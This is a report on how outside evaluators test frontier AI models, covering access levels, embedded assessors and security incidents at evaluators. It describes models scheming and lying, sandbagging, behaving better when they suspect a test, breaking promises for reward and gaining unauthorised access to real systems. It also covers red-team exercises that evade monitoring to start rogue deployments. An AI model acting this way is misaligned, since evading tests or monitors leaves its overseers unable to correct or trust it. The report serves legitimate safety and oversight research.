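On July 20, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, it published an account of a different problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff trying out a model built for long tasks had seen it fail in ways the company's pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access to the model, used the failures to design new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. No outsider could have found these failures, because nobody outside the company was using the model.

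The staff discovered this problem by using the model, and the formal tests had missed it. Similarly, after cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added a test that uses a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

Everyday use gives insiders an advantage that is hard to share. A company may have thousands of employees using a new model for real work, and some of them will notice odd behaviour long before an outside evaluator arrives. But someone still has to recognise what a colleague has seen and tell the right people, and the events of May show how this can go wrong.

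### Checking whether a fix works

Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation in London, has worked with OpenAI on two studies of whether models behave well for the right reasons. The first was about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to consult a set of rules against deception before acting. Apollo led the evaluations and much of the analysis.

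Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports results from 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging work, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that deception fell by just over half, from 31.4 to 14.2 percent, on a separate OpenAI test built to resemble real conversations. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the proportionally smaller improvement is a reason for caution about the larger one.

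In 4.5 percent of samples after the training, o3 mentioned in its hidden reasoning that it might be in a test, up from 2.3 percent before. When the researchers removed such thoughts, o3 took more covert actions, so some of the improvement may have come from the model behaving better when it suspected a test. Apollo needed access to the hidden reasoning to find this out. OpenAI granted that access for the length of the project but limited how fast Apollo could use it.

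The second study needed deeper access. A model that acts only to get a high score will look well behaved as long as the program scoring it rewards good behaviour. To detect this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the scorer rewarded finishing the task, and the other's said that it rewarded honesty. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that keeps promises regardless of its score should do much the same in either case.

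They tried this on saved checkpoints of o3 from a training run aimed at improving its capabilities:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when told the scorer rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told the scorer rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in the run, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a reward. An evaluator who saw only the late checkpoint could have measured the gap at that point but would not have known that it had grown. Apollo Research argues on similar grounds that outsiders should assess whole training runs, including the data and reward signals, because examining only the final model is not enough to detect scheming. But these checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that customers used.

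OpenAI and Apollo employees worked together on both studies. This gave Apollo access to models it could not otherwise have studied, but it also makes the studies less independent than a check by people who had no obligations to OpenAI.

### Testing a rival's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public interface. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the models and would have interfered with the tests. A nonprofit with the same permission could have done much of this work.

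The Claude models were very good at keeping hidden instructions secret but worse than OpenAI's o3 at resisting some jailbreaks. When asked factual questions without access to web browsing, they declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made up more answers. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that models that reason before answering resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

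OpenAI said that the problems Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. It particularly valued the scenarios outside its usual range, including one set on whistleblowing and another on "bizarre behavior". So the exchange mostly confirmed what OpenAI already knew, and what it added was mainly new scenarios to test.

A competitor is an unusual outsider because it has skilled staff and a commercial motive to find faults, but also has reasons to keep the exchange friendly while its own models are under examination. Two companies that build similar products in similar ways may also overlook the same problems.

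### How much another team helps

A small calculation shows why such overlap matters. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and any one team has a probability m of missing it. If n teams work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is m to the power n. In practice, teams share methods and assumptions. Suppose that in a share r of cases they all succeed or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. Then:

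chance that every team misses the flaw = r × m + (1 − r) × mⁿ

The table uses m = 0.4. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured m or r for AI safety teams.

| Number of teams | Fully independent (r = 0) | Alike in a quarter of cases (r = 0.25) | Alike in half of cases (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 22% | 28% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 12% | 21% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 10% | 20% |

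Four fully independent teams would almost always catch the flaw. If the teams are alike in half of cases, four of them still miss it about one time in five, and adding four more hardly helps. Halving that share reduces misses far more than doubling the number of teams. Extra teams help only to the extent that they differ from the existing ones.

Outside researchers can miss the same things as insiders if they rely on the same evidence and tools. Wijk and colleagues began with transcripts that OpenAI had selected, so they lacked anything OpenAI's search had missed. They had far too much material to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A second outside team using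 the same transcripts and model would have added less independent evidence than it appeared to.

The agreement between OpenAI's and Anthropic's findings in 2025 is hard to interpret for the same reason. When two teams report the same problems, there may be little left to find, or they may both have looked in the same places. A third group with different training and tools could help determine which is true.

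### Who chooses the questions

Before the Hugging Face investigation, METR had published a list of questions that outsiders should ask after such an incident. OpenAI agreed to six questions that closely matched ones on the list. The agreement did not cover whether the misconduct was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. At OpenAI's request, it also included a question about whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. That was a fair question, and the answer was largely yes, since an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the benchmark's tasks were impossible to solve as intended. But the answer to such a question might also make a company look less to blame.

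Outside researchers who work across companies can study wider patterns without any one company's permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. In its 2025 work with OpenAI, Apollo found covert behaviour in models from Google, Anthropic and xAI as well. A developer's safety team has good records of its own models but much less reason to investigate other companies' models.

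Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when a company pays for research on its own product. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review of medical evidence, pooled 75 papers. Studies sponsored by drug or device manufacturers reported favourable results about 27 percent more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions about 34 percent more often. Standard checks of the studies' methods did not find enough flaws to explain the difference.

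Selective publication can create such a gap. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner et al., 2008) compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the trial records held by the US drug regulator. In the journals, 94 percent of the trials appeared positive, but the regulator's own analyses rated only 51 percent as positive.

AI developers have at least as much room to be selective. They can choose which tests to run, which version of the model to test and which results to publish, and no outside body has a complete record of what they have tried. An outsider would need such a record to repeat Turner's comparison for AI safety tests.

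The size of the effect does not carry over to AI safety research, though. Most of the medical evidence is about whether treatments work, while safety research looks for harm. Cochrane had too little data on harms to say whether sponsorship affected those findings. Drug companies may also prefer to pay for trials of products they already expect to succeed, which could produce part of the gap without anyone slanting the results. And AI developers sometimes publish unwelcome findings. For example, OpenAI staff helped write the study in which o3 became more willing to break promises for reward.

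Outside researchers can still depend financially on the company they study. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI for their investigation, but they could not have analysed the transcripts in six days without the computing power it gave them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement for a review of the company's internal alignment tests.

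### Duplication, missing context and false alarms

Outside research often repeats what insiders have done. OpenAI had seen results like some of Anthropic's before the 2025 exchange. Repetition has some value because the public has more reason to believe a finding that does not come only from the company. But it also takes up the time of the company's staff, who have to collect data and answer questions. The Hugging Face investigators arrived while OpenAI was still trying to understand the incident. Duplicate work is harder to justify in research into new methods, where anyone can try a published technique.

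A stronger objection is that outsiders lack context. The messages on the agents' board made little sense without the surrounding transcripts. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times, and they needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the data had been put together. Their report improved greatly with each visit, which suggests that a short inspection can produce a misleading account even when everyone cooperates. More time and better records would fix much of this, while keeping outsiders away would leave the public with only the company's account.

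In the repeated-checking model, adding teams also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of four independent teams has a 10 percent chance of reporting a flaw in a sound AI model, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, for example, errors by the automatic grader made the Claude models appear weaker than o3. Once OpenAI accounted for those errors, the models performed about equally well. If a pause can end only when every evaluator is satisfied, a mistake like this could prolong it unnecessarily.

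False alarms from outside evaluators are easier to correct when the evaluators publish their methods and the developer can point to specific transcripts they misread. Nobody can correct a missed flaw until the model does something wrong, so it makes sense to tolerate some false alarms, provided that someone other than the developer and the evaluator can decide which alarms are real.

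## Levels of access to a model and what each allows

A developer that agrees to let outsiders study a model still has to decide how much access to give them. The table below lists levels of access, from what any customer has to what a trusted employee has.

| What the developer opens | Question outsiders can then study | New risk to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Can an ordinary user get harmful answers? | Little beyond bad publicity |
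| Interface with safeguards removed | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | Misuse, or a test that spills over onto real systems |
| Visible reasoning | Was the model unable to do a task, or unwilling? Did it suspect a test? | Rivals could train their own models on the reasoning |
| Fine-tuning | Does the model have abilities that prompting does not bring out? | Recipes for undoing safety training could leak |
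| Weights and internal activity | Does the model register things it never writes down? | Theft or reconstruction of the model |
| Checkpoints and training data | When did a behaviour appear, and what taught it? | Loss of training methods |
| Documents and staff | Do the company's safeguards and procedures work as it says? | Outsiders learn trade secrets, or facts that could lead to lawsuits |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, group most of these steps into three depths of access. Black-box access lets evaluators query a model and observe its outputs. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access lets them see all activations (the model's internal activity) and gradients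 (the signals that training uses to adjust the weights), and fine-tune the model towards any goal they define. Under these definitions, someone who queries checkpoints or reads raw reasoning still has black-box access, because both involve only the model's outputs.

Charnock and colleagues then combine depth with information and time to make three access levels, which they tie to standards in an EU code of practice:

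| Level | Model access | Information about the model | Working days | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints, raw reasoning and versions without safeguards | Mostly minimal, such as its standing instructions and the dangerous topics in its training data | At least 20 | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 | Large jumps in capability |
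| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Even AL1 gives far more access than a customer gets, and outside evaluators have often had less than AL1. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. Charnock and colleagues reported that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They thought developers could already offer AL2 without serious security risks. They also warned against trading one kind of access for another. A hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave can be very hard to find by prompting, even with the model's full documentation.

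### Testing without safeguards

When a public product's model refuses a dangerous request, or a separate filter blocks the answer, an evaluator cannot tell whether the model could have done the task. Evaluators therefore ask for a version with the filters switched off, or a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. A dishonest evaluator could use such a model to plan a cyberattack.

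In 2026, tests by honest evaluators led to security incidents. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the models reached the internet through a third party's misconfigured test environment. OpenAI disclosed that its models had also reached the public internet during tests that two outside partners ran with reduced safeguards.

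The UK AI Security Institute gave its agents internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs them. By October 1 it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

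Developers have made similar mistakes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so keeping unguarded models away from outsiders would not have prevented that attack. However, every additional test site is another place where someone can misconfigure the controls.

### Models that recognise a test

A black-box test assumes that a model will behave in use much as it behaves in the test. If the model can tell the two apart, that assumption may fail. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share b of real tasks, recognises a test with probability q, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Then:

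misbehaviour seen in testing = (1 − q) × b

If b is 5 percent and q is 90 percent, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.5 percent of runs. In 200 runs they would expect one case, compared with ten if the model never treated a run as a possible test. They might well attribute that case to chance, and black-box access gives them no good way to estimate q.

Models behave differently when they suspect a test, as o3 did in Apollo Research's work with OpenAI. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that o3's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent when researchers deleted such suspicions from its reasoning, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent when they added them. The researchers needed permission to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not include.

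Being able to read a model's reasoning but not edit it is of limited help, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model voiced a suspicion that it was being tested in 16 percent of samples, down from 43 percent for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of tests or might just show its awareness less, as Forkast reports. Anthropic could also use tools that read the internal activity of its own Mythos Preview model. It found signs of test awareness 6.5 percent of the time, while the model mentioned being in a test only 0.8 percent of the time.

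Internal access is also a partial remedy for models recognising when they are being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to this recognition in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same, and more generally to have whatever access the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from that rule. But its argument rests largely on experiments that developers ran or took part in, and those experiments found behaviour that black-box tests would have missed.

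### Auditing games

Some researchers have tried to measure how much access helps by hiding something in a model and asking others to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One bias favoured an unusual naming style in Python code. They also trained the model to conceal this aim when asked about it. Building the model took months, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

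Four teams who did not know the hidden aim then investigated the model. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the aim. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to access to the training data.

With only four teams, this could easily be luck. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The three successful teams had both weights and data, so the score alone doesn't show how much each helped. The only model in the game did have a hidden aim, so the game didn't measure how often the same methods would wrongly report one in a model without any. The game does show that skilled people with deep access can find an aim that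 a model has learned to conceal.

*AuditBench* (2026) points out that repeating the auditing game with the same people would not help, because they now know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes using AI agents instead, which can investigate the same model many times, so researchers can compare how often they succeed with and without a given tool. But those results are for AI agents, and human investigators may depend on different tools.

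A later game at the UK AI Security Institute was much harder for the investigators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta. Two of them did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

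At first, the investigating team of three or four people had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three models that were not sandbagging. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team did not know when to trust the probes.

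The team then spent another 80 person-hours on the same models, this time with permission to train them. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still got only two of the five right. Training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to bring every sandbagging model up to its full ability. It sometimes improved the innocent models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training more for removing possible sandbagging than for detecting it. Removing it may be enough for an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

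The extra hours may explain part of the improvement in the second stage. The models were also unusually hard to catch in one respect, because the first team had trained them specifically to fool the investigators. A model that picked up sandbagging by accident might reveal it in its reasoning. Like the Anthropic game, this one involved too few models and teams to show how often any method works, but the probes did badly enough to cast doubt on whether access to internal activity would be enough on its own to detect sandbagging.

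### Why the final checkpoint may be too late

Outside evaluators have usually received a model shortly before its public release, when training is finished or nearly finished. By then the company's staff may have been using it for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at this stage could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also do not examine the controls around the model, including whether the company's monitors cover everywhere it runs.

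Apollo also argues, in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), that a scheming model can escape detection only if it is good at judging when it could misbehave unnoticed and its reasoning is too obscure for researchers to work out what it would do in other circumstances. A half-trained model may not yet meet both conditions. It might reason openly about deceiving its trainers until further training removed the open reasoning but left the aim in place. Someone who tested only the finished model would then see nothing wrong.

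Apollo proposes that outsiders test checkpoints from different stages of training and inspect the training data, tasks and reward signals to find out whether the developer had been rewarding the bad behaviour. They could also review a log of what staff did when they noticed a problem. For example, staff who see alarming thoughts in a model's reasoning might respond by training it on more pleasant examples. Doing this once may be reasonable, but after many such corrections the model may simply have learned not to write those thoughts down.

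Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to see during training, since it might remain visible in the final model or be invisible throughout. Nobody has yet found a real case to practise on. Apollo intends to do these assessments itself, so it is not a neutral judge of whether they are needed. Its work with OpenAI gives some support for assessing models during training, because o3's readiness to break a promise for reward grew greatly over a training run. Outsiders could also do the assessments while training continued, so they would not delay the product as tests before release can.

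### Access without handing over the model

Apollo Research distinguishes two kinds of secrets that need different protection. Training data and raw reasoning are valuable to a rival mainly in bulk, so a developer can let evaluators work with them on its own machines and limit how much data leaves. Other secrets, such as an improvement to an algorithm, can be explained in a sentence or two. Once an evaluator understands one of these, the developer has to rely on a confidentiality agreement.

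Secure rooms let people see sensitive material without taking it away. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how other industries use them. In American patent cases, the other side's experts may read a company's source code on a secured computer, but they cannot take copies and someone logs every inspection. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems. An AI company could give visitors its own laptops, escort them and screen their notes before they leave. This would take time from its engineers, lawyers and security staff.

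Remote interfaces avoid some of that work. An evaluator could ask to record a particular part of the model's internal activity while it answers a set of questions. The developer would run the experiment on its own servers and return the recordings without releasing the weights. Some information could still leak, since researchers have shown that the probabilities in a model's output can reveal facts about its size and design. For training data, the evaluator could write questions for another AI model to apply to each example, and the developer could return only the scores. Apollo expects evaluators would still need to see some raw data to write good questions.

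Evaluators also need to keep their unpublished test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a good arrangement has to protect both sides. The sealed hardware in the Gemini trial did this for simple questions and answers, but current tools of this kind struggle with very large computations.

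Developers can also divide the work so that nobody has all the sensitive information. One evaluator might study the training data while another tests the safeguards, with a company employee checking whatever either of them wants to take home. But an evaluator may need to see several pieces together to understand a problem. In its 2026 review of Anthropic's monitoring, for example, METR found that changing one setting could cause the company's systems to mislabel the activity of internal agents, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of those systems.

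Evaluators could still take what they remember from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator may take a job with a competitor, like the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners. They argue that, with strong enough rules, evaluators could pose less of this risk than ordinary employees, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

### METR's security incidents

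In August 2026 METR, an outside evaluator, published an account of two incidents that spring in which attackers targeted it. METR had a lot to protect, because it had used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first *Frontier Risk Report*, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a login page. The researcher had used AI to write the software, and a flaw in the code silently turned off the login. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for the key that gave METR access to a developer's public models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing on that key. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests also use enormous amounts of computing and partly because the developer had given it free credits with no spending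 limit.

In May other attackers, who seemed to be after money and possibly access to frontier models, searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff. Around the same time, METR had accidentally put a search tool with a security flaw online. Someone who found the flaw could have read a database of unpublished test results, including some sensitive model outputs that should not have been there. An independent security researcher reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the tool in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

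METR and its security consultants believe that neither group obtained sensitive information, although no public body has checked this conclusion. METR has since hired a head of security, moved its public services onto separate systems and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys.

The direct harm was modest. In March, the researcher whose server was attacked had no access to sensitive models or data, so separating duties worked. The same protection partly failed in May, when sensitive outputs ended up in a database for less sensitive material. An evaluator that works with four developers is an attractive target, because one successful break-in could expose material from all of them. These incidents are a good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the developers' own machines, where evaluators can study it in secure rooms or through remote interfaces. They are a weaker argument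 against deep access, since METR itself had stored everything that was at risk.

### Research without an agreement

Most outside researchers have no agreement with a developer and use ordinary accounts, whose terms generally forbid attempts to get round the safeguards. Someone who tests a jailbreak could lose the account or, in principle, face a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban people who do such research in good faith and follow rules such as reporting a dangerous flaw privately before publishing it.

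In 2024 Shayne Longpre and a large group of other researchers called on AI companies to promise not to sue outside researchers or close their accounts. Several companies already protected people who looked for ordinary software bugs, but they protected research into how a model behaves less consistently. A promise not to sue is of limited use if an automatic system closes the researcher's account halfway through a study.

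In 2026 the most visible progress has been in agreements with evaluators that companies choose. Charnock and colleagues say that a company and an evaluator should settle terms, including legal protection, before an assessment inside the company. These agreements don't protect a university group that the company has not invited. That group still depends largely on each company's own policy, which the company can change. A safe harbour would probably be a small burden on developers, because it covers people who can already use the product, but it would not let those people see anything new.

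With open-weight models, researchers can take most of the steps in the first table without an agreement or the risk of a ban. Developers usually don't publish the checkpoints or training data, although a few do, such as the nonprofit Ai2 with its OLMo models.

The best open-weight models trail the leading public ones by some months, and the developers' internal models by more. This delay often matters little for developing methods. Taylor and colleagues showed on a Llama model that their probes were easy to mislead, and developers should now check for the same weakness before relying on such probes. A final trial on a frontier model matters most for methods meant to catch models that recognise tests or hide their reasoning. An outside group could develop a method on an open model, then ask a developer to run it on a frontier model through a remote interface. Both sides would learn whether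 the method still worked, and the developer would keep its weights.

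## Outside evaluators working inside the companies

An outsider with a remote interface can study a model but learns little about the company that runs it. Someone who works in the developer's offices can also read internal documents, ask staff why they made a decision and notice when staff depart from the company's rules. In the autumn of 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for embedded evaluators to do this, though on quite different terms.

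### Earlier visits

For years, outside organisations had tested models before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. Testers signed confidentiality agreements, received early checkpoints of models such as GPT-5 and ran their own tests for particular dangers. Some got versions with fewer safeguards or could read the model's reasoning.

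OpenAI sometimes asked outsiders to review its methods instead. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outside groups could have afforded to run that experiment. Over several weeks, outside reviewers examined the plans and results and recommended changes. OpenAI adopted some of them and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

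For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whole companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The participants let METR read their internal models' raw reasoning and told it how staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise as a periodic review rather than a permanent presence.

One part of that work was closer to embedding. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic, where he had to imagine he was an evil Claude and find a way to start a rogue deployment without getting caught. In a rogue deployment, AI agents run on the company's computers without its permission. He found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring. In October METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee also found new weaknesses.

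### How an embedded assessment runs

The developer first chooses an assessor. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for assessors who understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong and who neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it.

The two sides then agree on what the assessor will examine. OpenAI wants much of this work to focus on safety claims, which it defines as specific statements about a model that evidence can test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors check whether the evidence supports the argument and whether staff kept to its conditions.

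Apollo Research has designed its assessments in this way. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) reduces the broad idea of scheming to a narrower question, which is whether a model ever tries to subvert the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make four claims before it can safely continue:

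- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not suggest that the model is inclined towards it.
- The model never attempted it during use inside the company.
- The developer would detect any reasoning about subversion.

To check the first claim, an assessor needs the training data and reward signals. The third requires records of what the model did for the company's own staff, and even good records cannot fully establish it. Suppose an assessor reads n transcripts chosen at random, would recognise subversion in any of them, and finds none. At 95 percent confidence:

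highest plausible rate of subversion ≈ 3 / n

Even if the assessor found no subversion in 10,000 transcripts, the model might still attempt it in three of every 10,000 sessions, or 300 in a million. The assessor could not make this estimate if the company provided only transcripts its monitors had flagged, because the sample would leave out whatever the monitors had missed.

Once the developer and the outside evaluator have agreed on the scope, the developer vets the evaluator's staff. Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. It then provides devices and a temporary workspace on site. Transluce's staff can also use some of their own tools and tests.

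Assessors often discover what they need only after starting, as the Hugging Face investigators did. Transluce can ask for more access during its stay, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

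After the assessment, Transluce will show OpenAI its report before publishing it. OpenAI can request redactions, but the committee will receive the complete version. Transluce will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with conditions at other companies.

### Anthropic's programme

Six days after Amodei promised to embed evaluators, Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a large consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will test models, in part by attacking them to find weaknesses, and assess their alignment and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

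That would be at least $400 million a year between them. By comparison, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If the plans hold, commercial firms could soon do a large share of embedded evaluation. Accenture advises businesses on using AI, which should help it foresee problems in ordinary use, but it has less obvious experience of looking for a model that hides its aims.

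On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that they have company hardware and a place to work, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

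Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which developed a test of how much models know about virology. Anthropic was in early talks about evaluation work with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked.

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Embedded evaluators can read this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants them to follow a model through training, see how the company makes decisions about it, and speak directly to employees. They could then report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

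An early result suggests that METR is willing to disagree with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and much other unpublished data. Readers have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a related assessment.

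### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says it gives each assessor the access needed for its evaluation, which may include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible staff. Anthropic used its own risk team's access as the starting point for METR's, whereas OpenAI started with a set of tasks and decided what access each one required.

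Apollo has the most clearly defined task. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". They will check versions of Apollo's four claims in two stages. For the first, OpenAI will provide selected models, relevant training data, its monitoring systems and records of how staff intervened in training. Apollo plans two public reports and considers its right to explain the limits of its work essential to the agreement.

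METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access, so it may find failures that nobody had thought to make a claim about. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed to another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

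Transluce is due to begin a six-week pilot in early December on the tests that OpenAI uses to check a model's alignment after pretraining. It will examine whether those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. Goodfire will study the internal activity of models in training.

The table compares the main terms. A dash means that a term is unclear.

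| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks | — | — |
| **Staff** | Six | Six | — | — | — |
| **Models seen** | Close to what Anthropic's risk team can use | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | A handful, including at least one internal model | Checkpoints from one large training run | Internal activity of models in training |
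| **Training data** | Close to the risk team's access | Relevant data and records of interventions | Transcripts from earlier training runs | Sampled transcripts from the chosen run | — |
| **Internal messaging** | Close to the risk team's access to company tools | None | None | None | None |
| **Talking to employees** | Directly | Approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before talks with others | — | — | — |

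### What Altman promised

On September 12, the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman pledged that outside evaluators at OpenAI would have employee-like access too. Two months later, many safety researchers thought the company had granted much narrower access. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could use OpenAI's Slack, where employees message one another (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. Von Arx is the source for the table's four entries on internal messaging.

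Apollo is one of the organisations that can talk to employees, within limits. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators are missing.

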